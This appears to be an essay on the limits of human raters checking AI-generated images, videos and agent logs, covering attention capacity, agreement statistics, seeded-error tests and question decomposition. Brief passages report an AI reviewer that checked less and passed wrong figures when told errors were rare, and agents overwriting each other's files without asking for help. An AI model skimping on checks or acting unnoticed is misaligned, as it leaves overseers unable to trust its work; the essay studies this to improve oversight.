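If a robot can work alone for 8 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, the fan-out is 8/2 + 1 = 5, meaning one person can manage five robots. Helping each robot in turn takes 10 minutes, which is when the first one needs help again. The same calculation works for someone supervising AI agents that stop to ask for instructions.

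Five is a best case, since the formula assumes that the robots need help one at a time. If two stop together, one has to wait. The formula also leaves out the time a person takes to remember what a robot was doing. If that takes half a minute while the robot stands idle, the interaction time rises to 2.5 minutes and the fan-out drops to 4.2, so the person can keep only four robots fully busy.

When robots or agents affect one another, the formula's more serious omission is the time needed to check each pair for clashes. Suppose these checks take the supervisor half a minute per pair in every 10-minute round. Three robots need 6 minutes of help and 1.5 minutes of checks, but four need 8 minutes of help and 3 minutes of checks, which is more than the round allows. The fan-out has dropped from five to three, although the robots are as capable as before. The formula also assumes that the supervisor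 knows when a robot needs help, but an agent that has overwritten another agent's file may carry on without asking for any.

### From controllers to raters

The most useful finding for rating AI outputs is that people miss more relations between entities as traffic grows, and that how the entities move matters as well as how many there are. Eight cooks working at separate counters are like aircraft flying on parallel paths. If the cooks keep crossing paths, changing places and reaching past each other, a rater has more to check, even though there are still eight cooks. The miss rates are much less useful, since they range from 11% with about 15 aircraft to 65% with 17.

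Controllers have advantages over raters. They train for years and know exactly what counts as an error. Their screens label each aircraft with its identity, altitude and speed. A rater has to recognise each cook by sight and may be looking for anything from a swapped apron to an onion that falls apart too early. If controllers miss conflicts in heavy traffic despite these advantages, untrained raters are unlikely to do better in a single viewing of an equally busy scene.

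But controllers have to predict what will happen while new aircraft arrive, and they can't replay the last minute. A rater judges something that has already happened and can watch it again. Watching the six-second kitchen clip once for each of its 28 pairs would take 2 minutes 48 seconds, which is feasible if a project pays for the time. Replaying would help less with an error that involves three people, and checking a log of several thousand lines pair by pair would take far longer.

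Controllers can also simplify a scene by moving an aircraft to an empty altitude. This sometimes backfires. Abdul Rahman cites a study in which more than half of the automatic short-term conflict alerts were linked to another alert, which suggests that controllers' responses to one problem often helped to cause the next. A rater can't make the kitchen less crowded or slow the cooks' work, and can only look longer, look at less, or lower the criterion for reporting an error.

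Lowering the criterion for reporting a problem suits controllers much better than raters. If seven of every ten videos that raters marked as flawed were clean, and most of these mistakes were in crowded scenes, a reward model trained on the ratings could learn to prefer videos with fewer people.

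## How well people judge AI images, videos and agent logs

The most direct test of when raters stop noticing errors would use AI-made scenes that differ only in the number of entities. Researchers would plant a known error in half of the scenes, then compare hit rates and false-alarm rates for scenes with two, four, eight and sixteen people. The following studies were designed for other purposes, so their evidence is indirect. They compare portraits with group pictures, short clips with long ones, or simple prompts with complicated ones, and other things change along with the number of entities. Some also measure how often raters agree, or which output they prefer, rather than whether they find the errors.

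### Telling AI images from photographs

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a public website where people looked at one image at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. In the main phase, from February to June 2024, 37,568 people gave 539,749 answers about 450 AI images and 149 photographs. They were right about 76% of the time on AI images and 74% on photographs.

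The researchers sorted the images into four types, ranked from least to most complex. Portraits show one person's face and torso, and full figures show one person's whole body and surroundings. Posed groups show several people arranged for the camera, and candid groups show several people in the middle of an activity. Accuracy did not fall from the first type to the last, as it would have if people simply lost track as scenes filled up.

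| Scene type | Correct on AI images | Correct on photographs | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 72.7% | 71.1% | 44 points |
| Full figure | 77.2% | 75.5% | 53 points |
| Posed group | 76.2% | 76.7% | 53 points |
| Candid group | 73.4% | 74.8% | 48 points |

The last column is the hit rate (AI images called AI) minus the false-alarm rate (photographs called AI). For portraits, the false-alarm rate is 100 − 71.1 = 28.9%, which leaves a difference of about 44 points. Subtracting false alarms matters because people were suspicious at the start, when they called 63% of images fake, although this bias shrank after a few images.

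Kamali and colleagues conclude that accuracy rises with complexity, but their averages only partly support this. Accuracy rose clearly only between portraits and full figures, which both contain one person. On AI images, accuracy was 1 point lower for posed groups than for single full figures, and almost 4 points lower for candid groups. They also point out that 16% of portraits, but only 3% of posed groups, were among the tenth of AI images that people identified least often. Portraits therefore seem unusually hard, but this doesn't mean that groups are easy.

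One reason is that a portrait offers little to inspect. The background is often blurred, the pose is simple, and so many real portraits are retouched that smooth skin isn't proof of AI generation. A group picture has more hands, faces and clothes that the generator may have got wrong, and a viewer needs to spot only one error to recognize the image as AI-generated. Each added person therefore gives the viewer more possible errors to find but leaves less attention for each.

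### How the choice of images affects the result

The researchers made more than 3,000 images and kept the 450 that didn't look obviously artificial at first glance. To measure the effect of this selection, they took 39 of the 450 and generated at least 11 new images from each one's prompt, without choosing among them. The original images were harder to recognise as AI than 84% of the 482 new ones.

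Some prompts produced convincing pictures much more often than others. Requests for a portrait of an American faculty member tended to produce images that people took for real, while requests for a family photo of an astronaut with her husband and two toddlers tended to produce obvious fakes. Group scenes may therefore have needed heavier selection. If so, unselected group images would be easier to identify as fake than the ones in the experiment.

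A second step probably narrowed the gap between scene types further. Before comparing them, Kamali and colleagues excluded every image that people had identified correctly more than 90% of the time, which removed 68 AI images and 4 photographs. They mention that images other than portraits were especially hard to make without obvious flaws, so the exclusion probably lowered average accuracy more for complex scenes than for portraits. For example, if six of ten group images had an accuracy of 75% and the other four had 95%, removing those four would lower the average from 83% to 75%.

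The mix of generators also differed between scene types. Stable Diffusion had trouble generating groups, so 75% of its images in the experiment were portraits, compared with 30% for Midjourney and Firefly. On portraits alone, accuracy differed by about 3 points among the three generators, which suggests that the mix had little effect on the portrait average. It could have had a larger effect for groups.

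All of these images came from generators available in 2024. Generators have improved a great deal since, so the 76% is probably too high for current images. The effect on the pattern across scene types is harder to predict. If newer generators draw a single person almost perfectly but still make mistakes in crowds, the margin by which groups are easier to identify than portraits could grow. If they also get most of the crowd right, a rater would have to search many people for one error, and the limits on attention should matter more.

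### Errors that take time to find

After a person's first five images, the website gave each image a randomly chosen time limit. People correctly identified 72% of AI images after one second, 77% after five, 80% after ten and 82% after twenty. Their accuracy on photographs rose from 72% to 77% in the first five seconds, then stopped improving. A plausible reason is that a longer look may reveal a flaw in an AI image, but nothing in a photograph proves that it is real.

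The extra time helped a lot on some images. For one of them, 27% of people recognised it as AI after one second and 70% did after twenty. With unlimited time, people improved by 18% on images with what the researchers call functional flaws, such as slack guitar strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket, and by 11% on images with flaws in anatomy. Functional flaws often lie away from the main subject, so people may need a few seconds to notice them.

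People's comments are consistent with this. About 61% mentioned anatomy and 21% mentioned functional flaws. Yet the researchers found functional flaws in 59% of the 218 AI images that people judged with less than 80% accuracy, and anatomical flaws in 51%. The comparison is rough because the comments also covered easier images and a language model sorted them. Still, the pattern resembles the flicker experiments, in which people noticed changes to central objects sooner than changes to marginal ones.

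About 30% of the comments mentioned style, such as glossy skin or dramatic lighting, so some people may have answered correctly without finding a particular error. People can also misjudge an image that has several flaws. Only 38% identified one picture as AI-generated, even though it had flaws in a woman's hand, the texture of her face, the table and the wall panels.

### Physical errors in short videos

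*Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary viewers notice when a video breaks the laws of physics. The researchers had five generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, make each clip from the first frame and a description of a real video. Sixteen untrained people then watched silent clips, half real and half generated, and judged whether each looked physically realistic. The researchers had checked beforehand that the generated clips contained clear errors.

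They scored the viewers with Youden's J, the share of real clips judged realistic minus the share of generated clips judged realistic. Since every generated clip had an error and no real clip did, J is also the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate:

J = R − G = (1 − G) − (1 − R)

Here R and G are the shares of real and generated clips, respectively, that viewers called realistic. The hit rate is 1 − G, and the false-alarm rate is 1 − R.

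J was between 25% and 37% for clips filmed from a third-person viewpoint, depending on the generator, and between 48% and 62% for first-person clips, such as a cook's view of their own hands. The researchers describe this as reliable detection. These scores are clearly better than chance, but 25% is low when every generated clip contains a clear error. At that score, a viewer who never raised a false alarm would have missed 75% of the flawed clips, and one with a false-alarm rate of 15% would have missed 60%. The instructions probably contributed to the misses, because they told viewers to call a clip realistic unless they saw a clear error.

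The low scores show that people miss many errors even when there are few things to follow. When the researchers chose the third-person source videos, they removed densely crowded scenes and scenes with many interacting objects, and they looked for clips with one main physical event. A rater's hit rate in a crowded scene therefore has to be compared with the hit rate in simple scenes, because a rater who misses an error in a scene with eight cooks might also have missed it in a scene with two.

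First-person videos may contain worse errors, which could explain why they seem easier to judge. Trained experts using slow-motion playback found errors in 93.5% of the generated first-person videos and 83.3% of the third-person ones. They also found more errors per video in the first-person set (1.56 against 1.28) and rated those errors slightly more severe. The researchers suggest that generators have had less first-person video to learn from and handle camera movement poorly.

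How well viewers did also depended on what was happening in the clip. In third-person clips, they were better at noticing errors in how rigid objects moved and solid ones bent than errors involving light or heat. In first-person clips, they did best when something was being cut, broken or mixed, and worse with heating, friction and flowing liquids or grains. Viewers can see a wrong shape directly, but to judge whether butter melts too quickly, they need to know how fast it normally melts. A rater watching the kitchen should therefore be more likely to notice a carrot that rejoins itself after being cut than a sauce that thickens too soon.

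J also rose with the speed of events in the clips, for all three generators that the researchers analysed in this way. In the tracking experiments, by contrast, faster objects were harder to follow. The researchers attribute the rise in J to generators being worse at rapid events, which would make the errors larger and easier to see. In any comparison of simple and complex AI scenes, the rater's task and the size of the errors change together, and the overall score can't separate their effects.

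### Longer clips and lower agreement

*RoboGaze* (2026) includes much longer videos. Its test set has 914 generated clips of robots handling objects, lasting from 5 seconds to almost two and a half minutes. Two trained annotators independently watched each clip and recorded every failure they saw, when it happened and how serious it was. They agreed less on longer clips.

| Clip length | Number of clips | Agreement that the clip contains a failure (κ) | Overlap of the marked time spans |
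|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 seconds | 619 | .77 | .64 |
| 15 to 40 seconds | 165 | .71 | .56 |
| 40 to 80 seconds | 95 | .67 | .54 |
| Over 80 seconds | 35 | .63 | .50 |

A long clip doesn't necessarily contain many entities. A clip of one arm stacking blocks may never have more than a few things to follow at once, however long it runs. In this test set, length is also confounded with the type of task, since the longest clips come mainly from two-armed robots. The last row contains only 35 clips.

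The fall in κ doesn't necessarily mean that the annotators missed more, either. Cohen's κ compares the agreement between two raters with the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often the raters report a failure. Suppose two raters agree on 90.5% of the clips and each flags 70% of them. Chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, so κ is .77. If each flags 85% and they agree just as often, chance agreement rises to 74.5% and κ falls to .63. Longer clips have more time for something to go wrong, so annotators may well have flagged more of them. That could explain the whole fall from .77 to .63, even if the annotators agreed just as often.

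This arithmetic doesn't explain why the annotators' time spans also overlapped less in longer clips. They may have found different failures, or disagreed about when the same failures began. Agreement also varied at least as much with the type of failure as with length. κ was .81 for deviations from the robot's instructions, such as picking up the wrong object, .63 for physically implausible events, and .58 for problems with visual quality.

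The annotators recorded 98 objects that disappeared and 41 that swapped identity. The difference could arise because people notice disappearances more easily than swaps, or because the generators made fewer swaps. We can't tell how many swaps the annotators missed without knowing how many the videos contain.

These annotators also worked far more carefully than most raters can. They watched each clip once for the general idea and again to find possible failures, then went over those slowly to mark where each one started and ended. One pass took about 24 times the length of the clip, so the six-second kitchen video would take almost two and a half minutes. Clips longer than 40 seconds made up only 14% of the set but took nearly half of the labelling time.

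### When raters agree and are wrong

Raters who miss the same errors still agree with each other, so agreement can be high even when accuracy is low. Suppose 100 kitchen clips include 40 with an obvious error, 30 where the only error is that two people's aprons are swapped, and 30 with no error. If every rater catches the obvious errors, misses the swaps and marks the error-free clips correctly, they agree on all 100 clips but are right about only 70.

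Ann and Ben both flag only the 40 obviously flawed clips. They agree about every clip, so κ is 1, but they miss all the swaps, and their hit rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%. Cara and Dan each catch 80% of the flawed clips and wrongly flag 10% of the clean ones, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on only 72% of the clips, which gives a κ of .43. Yet Cara and Dan each judge 83 clips correctly on average, compared with 70 each for Ann and Ben.

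A project team that chose raters by κ would prefer Ann and Ben. The team would also have no reason to seek another opinion on the 30 swaps, because nobody disagreed about them. Cara and Dan's disagreements are more useful because they identify clips worth checking again.

Crowded scenes could raise or lower agreement between raters. Two raters who watch different cooks will find different errors and agree less, but if both watch the cook in the middle, they will miss the same swap at the edge and agree perfectly. The fall in agreement with clip length in *RoboGaze* is therefore weak evidence that accuracy fell, and a steady κ in crowded scenes would be equally weak evidence that accuracy did not fall.

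### Preferences when the prompt describes more relations

In one experiment, raters' preferences became clearer as the prompt grew more complicated. *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (Ye, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents StruPO, a system that rewrites a user's prompt to make the image more attractive without losing what the user asked for. Fifteen people compared images from StruPO with images from rival systems for 2,000 prompts. They saw the original prompt and chose the image that matched it better, or declared a tie. The majority vote decided each comparison.

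The researchers then grouped the prompts by number of relations. For example, "a woman sitting next to a window" contains one relation. The table shows StruPO's margin, which is the percentage of prompts it won minus the percentage it lost.

| Rival system | One relation | Two relations | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptist | 6 points | 8 points | 16 points |
| VisualPrompter | 6 points | 9 points | 17 points |
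| GPT-4o with a few examples | 3 points | 6 points | 14 points |

Ties became rarer as prompts included more relations. In comparisons with VisualPrompter, they fell from 34% of prompts with one relation to 27% of those with three or more. If the extra relations had overwhelmed the raters, their choices should have become more random, the margins should have shrunk, and ties should probably have become more common.

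This could happen even if the raters were no better at judging complex images. Suppose one system gets each relation right 70% of the time and another 60%, close to the rates an automatic check gave StruPO (about 70%) and Promptist (about 61%). Suppose also that a perfect rater picks the image with more correct relations. With one relation, the better system wins 28% of comparisons and loses 18%, a margin of 10 points. With three relations, it wins 44% and loses 24%, a margin of about 19 points. The margin grows because the better system has more chances to show its advantage, not because the rater improves.

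The real margins grew by about as much as in this example, which suggests that the raters coped with three relations. Their accuracy could still have fallen moderately, because nobody knows how many broken relations they missed. Three is also a small number, and the prompt told the raters exactly which relations to check, whereas a rater looking for any interaction error among eight cooks has no such list.

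People also disagreed about which image matched the prompt better, with a Fleiss' κ of only .43. Taking the majority of fifteen opinions removes much of this noise, so a single rater would probably show a weaker version of the pattern.

### Experts reading agent logs

Experts found agent logs difficult to judge even when they had as much time as they needed. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* by Zhang and colleagues, three experts spent 23 to 31 hours each, or about 27 minutes of expert time per failed run. Part of the difficulty was that a log doesn't contain everything needed to judge it. If an agent failed to find a fact on the web, the expert had to visit the same websites to see whether the fact was there.

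The three experts each labelled a third of the logs alone. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed, and finally each checked another's work. This process probably removed many mistakes, but it also means that their final agreement can't be used to measure accuracy.

Some of the longest logs are missing from the results. One system produced such long logs that annotating them all would have been too complex, so the researchers used only 30 randomly chosen tasks from one of its two test sets. They found that accuracy fell as logs grew longer, but this finding was for machine judges, not people.

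*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps experts' disagreements instead of resolving them. Three experts with between five and more than ten years of experience independently read 289 logs. They judged whether each step was a cause of the failure, explained each failure they marked, and wrote what the agent should have done instead. Of the steps that at least one expert marked as a cause, all three marked only 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and just one marked the remaining 56.1%.

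In and colleagues argue that most such disagreements are legitimate. For example, one expert may think an agent should have searched the web first, while another thinks it was reasonable to start by writing code. They will then blame different steps for the same failure, though neither has overlooked anything. On this view, there is often no single correct step to blame, so it makes little sense to ask how accurately experts find it.

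But experts missing errors could partly explain the same figures. Suppose every marked step was a real failure and each expert had a 44% chance of noticing any given failure. All three would then mark 10% of the steps that anyone marked, two would mark 39% and one would mark 50%. The actual shares marked by all three and by only one are both higher, so the steps can't all have been equally easy to notice. Some failures seem to have been obvious to everyone, while others were either debatable or easy to miss, and we can't tell which from the counts alone.

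It should be easier to settle whether an agent deleted another agent's file, which is a matter of fact, than whether it ought to have searched the web first, which is a matter of opinion. But an expert who doesn't mark the deletion may have missed it, or may have seen it and decided that it didn't cause the failure. The written explanations don't show which happened, because only the experts who marked the step explained their decision.

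The experts also spent less time per step on longer logs, even though a step in a longer log has more earlier steps that it might contradict. The 169 logs from a hand-built system had 33 steps on average, and each expert spent about 31 minutes on each log, or roughly 56 seconds per step. The 120 logs from automatically built systems had 8 steps on average and took about 14 minutes each, or roughly 105 seconds per step.

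The experts may have needed less time per step on the longer logs because those logs all came from the same system, which they would have got to know well. They may also have read those logs less thoroughly. If so, they were most likely to miss continuity errors between distant steps.

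## Estimating the point at which raters stop detecting errors

In the studies of AI outputs, other things changed along with the number of entities, so their results can't show at what number raters start to miss errors. A simple illustrative model gives a first estimate, based on assumptions rather than data. An experiment with planted errors could test it.

### A rater who checks four entities

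Suppose a rater picks K of the n entities in a scene at random, checks those perfectly and ignores the rest. If the scene has one error and it lies in a single entity, the rater finds it with probability K/n. To find an interaction error between two entities, the rater has to be watching both, which has the probability

K(K − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

The table uses a K of 4, the usual estimate from tracking experiments.

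| Entities in the scene | Error in one entity found | Error between two found | Error among three found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 50% | 21% | 7% |
| 12 | 33% | 9% | 2% |

Detection falls steadily once n exceeds K, so the limit depends on how many misses a project can accept. If raters must catch at least half of the errors, scenes can have up to eight entities for entity errors but only five for interaction errors. If K is 2, which may be more realistic when raters have to remember who is who, those limits drop to four and two.

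### Why frequent errors hide the limit

A crowded scene from a poor generator may contain several errors, and a rater needs to find only one to know that the scene is flawed. Suppose each entity is flawed with probability e, independently of the others. The scene contains at least one flaw with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, and the rater's K entities contain at least one with probability 1 − (1 − e)ᴷ. The rater therefore recognises this share of the flawed scenes:

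[1 − (1 − e)ᴷ] / [1 − (1 − e)ⁿ]

| Chance that an entity is flawed | Flawed scenes noticed, 8 entities | Flawed scenes noticed, 12 entities |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71% | 63% |
| 5% | 55% | 40% |
| 1% | 51% | 35% |
| Close to 0 | 50% | 33% |

As e approaches zero, the share falls to K/n, because a flawed scene then almost always has just one error. The rater is equally attentive in the top and bottom rows, finding half of the individual errors among eight entities in both. With a poor generator, though, a rater who misses one error in a scene often catches another and so still recognizes the scene as flawed.

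As the generator improves, the rater therefore misses a larger share of the flawed scenes, even though fewer get through overall. With eight entities, flawed scenes that the rater passes make up 24% of all scenes when e is 20%, and less than 4% when e is 1%. But in the second case the rater passes about half of the flawed scenes, which makes it hard for a developer to remove the last errors.

If raters don't flag a larger share of scenes as the scenes get more crowded, they are probably missing some flaws. Checking for this doesn't require knowing which scenes are flawed. In the model, when e is 20%, the rater flags 59% of scenes whether they have four, eight or twelve entities, while the share that are flawed rises from 59% to 83% and then 93%.

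This is one possible explanation for the result of the image experiment by Kamali and colleagues, in which people recognised AI-made groups about as often as AI-made pictures of one person. Participants had to identify every AI image, whether or not it had a visible flaw. In the model, the chance of finding a flaw in an AI image rises with each added person up to K people, then stays level, so this kind of experiment might not reveal the limit. The model doesn't explain why portraits were harder to judge than full figures.

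Rare errors could also lead raters to check less. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models a worker who weighs the time it takes to check AI work against the harm from a missed error. The rarer the worker believes errors to be, the sooner it makes sense to stop checking. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked business briefs with nine figures each. When its instructions made errors seem ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment had no human reviewers, but a rater who hears that a generator is excellent has the same reason to check less.

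### What replaying can fix

One objection is that raters can rewatch a clip. If a rater can check four people per viewing (K = 4), two viewings are enough to check all eight people in a clip, as long as the rater watches a different four each time.

Checking every pair takes longer. Each person has seven possible partners, and one viewing covers only three of them, so each person has to be in at least three viewings. That makes 24 places to fill, four per viewing, so the rater needs at least six viewings. Six are enough if the rater follows this plan:

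| Viewing | People to watch |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 7, 8 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 5 | 3, 4, 7, 8 |
| 6 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |

This takes 36 seconds for the six-second kitchen clip. Mathematicians call such a plan a covering design, and *New constructions for covering designs* (Gordon, Kuperberg and Patashnik, 1995) lists the smallest ones known. For groups of four, the numbers grow as follows.

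| People in the scene | Viewings to cover each person | To cover every pair | To cover every three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| 12 | 3 | 12 | 57 |
| 16 | 4 | 20 | 140 |

Raters can therefore catch most entity errors by replaying the clip, and in short clips they can also catch errors between two people. Replaying soon becomes impractical for errors that involve three people.

Few raters would follow a written plan. Without one, the benefit of replaying depends on whether a rater who misses an error once will miss it again. A rater who picks four of the eight people at random for each viewing has a 76% chance of catching an error between two people within six viewings. Replaying doesn't help at all if the rater watches the same four every time.

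Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, tested whether people miss targets at random or keep missing the same ones. Students looked for a letter T among 17 or 35 Ls, and every display appeared twice. The share of targets missed both times should equal the product of the two miss rates if misses are random, and the smaller of the two rates if students always miss the same targets. When the letters were easy to see, the misses were almost entirely random, so a second look would help. But Li, Wolfe and Hulleman (2025), in a follow-up also titled *Errors in visual search*, report that some misses recur when the letters are harder to make out.

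The same method would work for raters. If P₁ and P₂ are the miss rates on the two viewings and P₁₂ is the share missed both times, the share of errors that a rater would never find is

d = (P₁₂ − P₁P₂) / (1 − P₁ − P₂ + P₁₂).

Suppose raters miss 30% of errors on each viewing and 20% on both. Then d is 0.11/0.60, or 18%. More replays could reduce the other misses, but these raters would still overlook almost one error in five.

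### A test with seeded errors

A seeded error is a known error that researchers plant in test material to see whether raters find it. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used seeded errors to test how well people check AI output. Twelve experts reviewed the scores, from 1 to 5, that an AI judge had given to teaching videos. The researchers had secretly changed some of the scores, and 26 of these changes were suitable for analysis. The experts objected to 44% of the changed scores and to 10% of the 80 scores that were about right. They caught 29% of two-point changes, 41% of three-point changes and 55% of four-point changes.

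The size of an error can therefore affect detection as much as the number of entities might, so a test that varies the number of entities has to keep error size constant. One way to do this is to show each seeded error to people who know exactly where to look, and keep only the errors that nearly all of them see. If raters miss one of these errors in the main test, it is unlikely to be because the error was too faint.

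The test also needs error-free clips to measure false alarms. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best AI reviewer caught 71. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so that figure alone doesn't show how reliable the reviewer is. The error-free clips should be filmed or computer-animated, because AI-generated clips often contain errors.

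The researchers would make four versions of each scene: one clean, one with an entity error such as a six-fingered hand, one with a continuity error such as an apron swap, and one with an interaction error such as an onion that falls apart before the knife touches it. Each rater should see only one version of each scene. Hollingworth and colleagues did this with their hidden faces by rotating the versions among three groups, so that differences between scenes couldn't distort the comparison.

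Changing the number of people usually changes the spacing too, since twelve people in the same kitchen stand closer together than four. To avoid this, the researchers could always show twelve people and mark four, eight or all twelve at the start as those who might be involved in an error. Speed, spacing, duration and the error would then be the same however many people were marked. Real clips don't have these marks, so a second version of the test should vary the actual number of people.

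Half of the clips at every set size should be flawed. Otherwise raters could become more cautious about reporting errors where errors are rarer, which could look like a capacity limit.

### Separating missed errors from caution

To tell lower sensitivity from greater caution, researchers use a measure called d′ ("d-prime"). Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, define it as the distance between the average flawed case and the average clean case, as they seem to the observer, in standard deviations. It comes from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

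d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the rater can't tell flawed clips from clean ones. The table shows invented results from such a test.

| People in the scene | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 8 | 69% | 7% | 2.0 |
| 12 | 50% | 16% | 1.0 |

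The raters only became more cautious as the number of people rose from four to eight, but they got worse at telling flawed clips from clean ones between eight and twelve. The hit rate alone would make this look like a steady decline. Subtracting false alarms from hits doesn't fully correct this, because the difference falls from 68 points to 62 between the first two rows even though sensitivity is the same.

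If raters make no false alarms, z(F) is infinite. Caruso and colleagues replaced rates of zero with 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials, so zero false alarms on 200 clean clips would count as a rate of 0.25%. The measure d′ also assumes that impressions of flawed and clean clips are normally distributed with equal variance. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes-or-no answers can't test this assumption, so it would be better to have raters rate their confidence on a scale. A report should give H and F as well as d′, so that readers can apply a different model.

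### How many trials

The standard error of a hit rate is √[H(1 − H)/N]. With 200 flawed trials and a hit rate of 50%, it is about 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 7 points either way. In a scene with eight entities, K would be 4, give or take about half an entity. The standard error of the difference in hit rate between two set sizes is 5 points, so the test would reliably detect a drop of about 14 points but could easily miss one of 5.

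Testing three kinds of error at four set sizes, with 200 flawed trials for each combination, requires 2,400 flawed trials. An equal number of clean trials brings the total to 4,800. If each trial takes 15 seconds, 40 raters could divide the work and finish in half an hour.

This calculation treats the trials as independent, which they aren't if many raters see the same clip. If 20 raters see each of ten flawed clips and their answers to the same clip have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error rises from 3.5 to 6 percentage points. Using many clips with a few raters each is therefore better. The analysis should also account for repeated ratings of the same clip, as Dong and colleagues did by resampling whole videos instead of single answers.

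### Where the model fails

Real raters guess, so researchers have to correct the hit rate for guessing before they use it to estimate K, as they do in change-detection experiments.

Some errors are so obvious that a rater will notice them even without watching the right entity. If 30% of errors are like this, a rater with a K of 4 will catch 53% of single errors among twelve entities, and fitting the model will give a K of 6.4. This is another reason to match seeded errors for visibility.

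Raters also don't choose whom to watch at random. If eight cooks work in four obvious pairs, a rater can watch two whole pairs and catch half of the interaction errors within pairs, rather than the 21% expected from random choice. The model therefore underestimates how often raters catch errors between obvious partners, but not how often they catch errors between unrelated people, such as two cooks who swap aprons without meeting.

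In *Counting the Bandages*, the chance of finding an error rises gradually with the time spent looking, contrary to the model's assumption that raters watch some entities perfectly and ignore the rest. Suppose a rater divides the time equally among all the entities and finds half of the errors when there are eight. The same formula then gives 75% with four entities and 37% with twelve, compared with 100% and 33% in the model. The two accounts differ most in small scenes, so a test between them has to include such scenes. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) gives some evidence for both. Viewers who mistook an AI-generated clip for real had looked more at areas away from the error, as the model would predict. But that clip contained only three balls, few enough for a rater with a K of 4 to check them all.

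The most serious objection is that hit rates can fall as entities are added even when attention has no limit. Suppose a rater examines every entity equally well, but sometimes a normal hand looks odd or a malformed one looks normal. With more entities, it is more likely that some normal one will look odd, so the rater needs stronger evidence to keep false alarms from rising. If flawed entities look worse than normal ones by three standard deviations on average, and the rater keeps false alarms at 10% of clean scenes, the hit rate is 87% with four entities, 80% with eight and 76% with twelve. *The psychophysics of visual search* concludes that theories of this kind can explain simple visual search without limited capacity, whereas theories in which people either detect a target or guess generally can't.

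Tracking and memory experiments give better reasons to expect a real limit in moving scenes, but researchers should still check for one with a seeded-error test. They could play the whole clip and only then ask about one person, such as whether the cook on the left is still wearing the same apron. The rater would have to watch everyone, but the other people couldn't cause a false alarm about that cook. If accuracy still fell as the number of people grew, limited attention or memory would be the likely cause.

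## Splitting one judgment into smaller ones

Decomposition replaces one judgment of a whole scene with several judgments of its parts. It should help most when raters miss errors because they never looked at the people involved. But it also gives raters many more chances to raise a false alarm, and some errors are no longer visible once a scene is divided.

### From a prompt to a list of questions

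Suppose a prompt asks for a cook in a blue apron, holding a red pan, to the left of a cook in a green apron. The first step is to list the entities and relations the prompt requires, such as who wears which apron and who holds the pan. Each item then becomes a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the cook on the left wearing a blue apron?" Raters answer these questions, and a fixed rule combines their answers.

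Researchers developed this procedure to evaluate images automatically. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the early methods. TIFA uses templates to write questions about the objects, attributes and relations in a prompt, and a vision model answers them. The Davidsonian Scene Graph turns the prompt into a graph of entities and relations, then checks each one. In *VisExMEM* (2026), a language model splits the caption into claims without seeing the image. People then judge each claim separately, or say that they can't tell, and also rate how well the caption was split.

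The wording of the questions affects how often people agree on the answers. In *NegT2IBench* (2026), 36 people checked statements about 600 images, with three people per image. All three gave the same answer for 88% of the affirmative statements but only 70% of the negated ones. "Is every cook bareheaded?" may therefore get more consistent answers than "Is it true that no cook is wearing a hat?"

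Some questions make sense only if the answer to an earlier one is yes. If the pan is missing, nobody can say whether it is red or who is holding it. The Davidsonian Scene Graph therefore makes such questions depend on the one about whether the object exists. Without this dependency, a single missing object counts as several failures, which Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque (2026) call double penalization in *Imag-Eval*.

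The kitchen prompt might produce seven questions: two about whether the cooks are there, two about their aprons, and three about the pan (whether it exists, whether it is red, and whether the left cook is holding it). If only the pan is missing, the image passes four of seven questions, or 57%. Skipping the two questions that depend on the pan being there raises this to four of five, or 80%. But an image in which the pan is blue and the wrong cook is holding it passes five of seven, or 71%. With skipping, a generator that leaves out the pan would therefore score better than one that draws it badly, so a project may prefer to count a missing object more heavily.

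### Comparing every person with every other

A prompt specifies what each person should look like, but a swap can involve any two people, so a rater or program has to compare everyone with everyone else to find swaps. *MultiBind* (Tian, Mao and colleagues, 2026) makes these comparisons for still images.

They began with 508 real photographs of two to four people, 1,527 people in all. They made a reference picture of each person with a standard pose and expression, and a picture of each background with everyone removed. An image generator receives these pictures and a detailed prompt, 474 words long on average, and has to recreate the photograph. Its output is then judged against the original.

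Software finds the people in the generated image and normally pairs them with the people in the photograph from left to right. It measures how similar they are in face, appearance (which includes clothes), pose and expression. It compares each generated person with their own original in the photograph and with everyone else there. For each of the four dimensions, this gives a matrix:

Δ[i, j] = S_gen[i, j] − S_real[i, j]

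S_gen[i, j] is the similarity between generated person i and real person j, and S_real[i, j] is the similarity between real people i and j. The subtraction keeps a resemblance already in the photograph, such as that between two cooks in matching white jackets, from counting as a mix-up.

The table gives invented appearance values for an image in which the left and middle cooks have swapped aprons.

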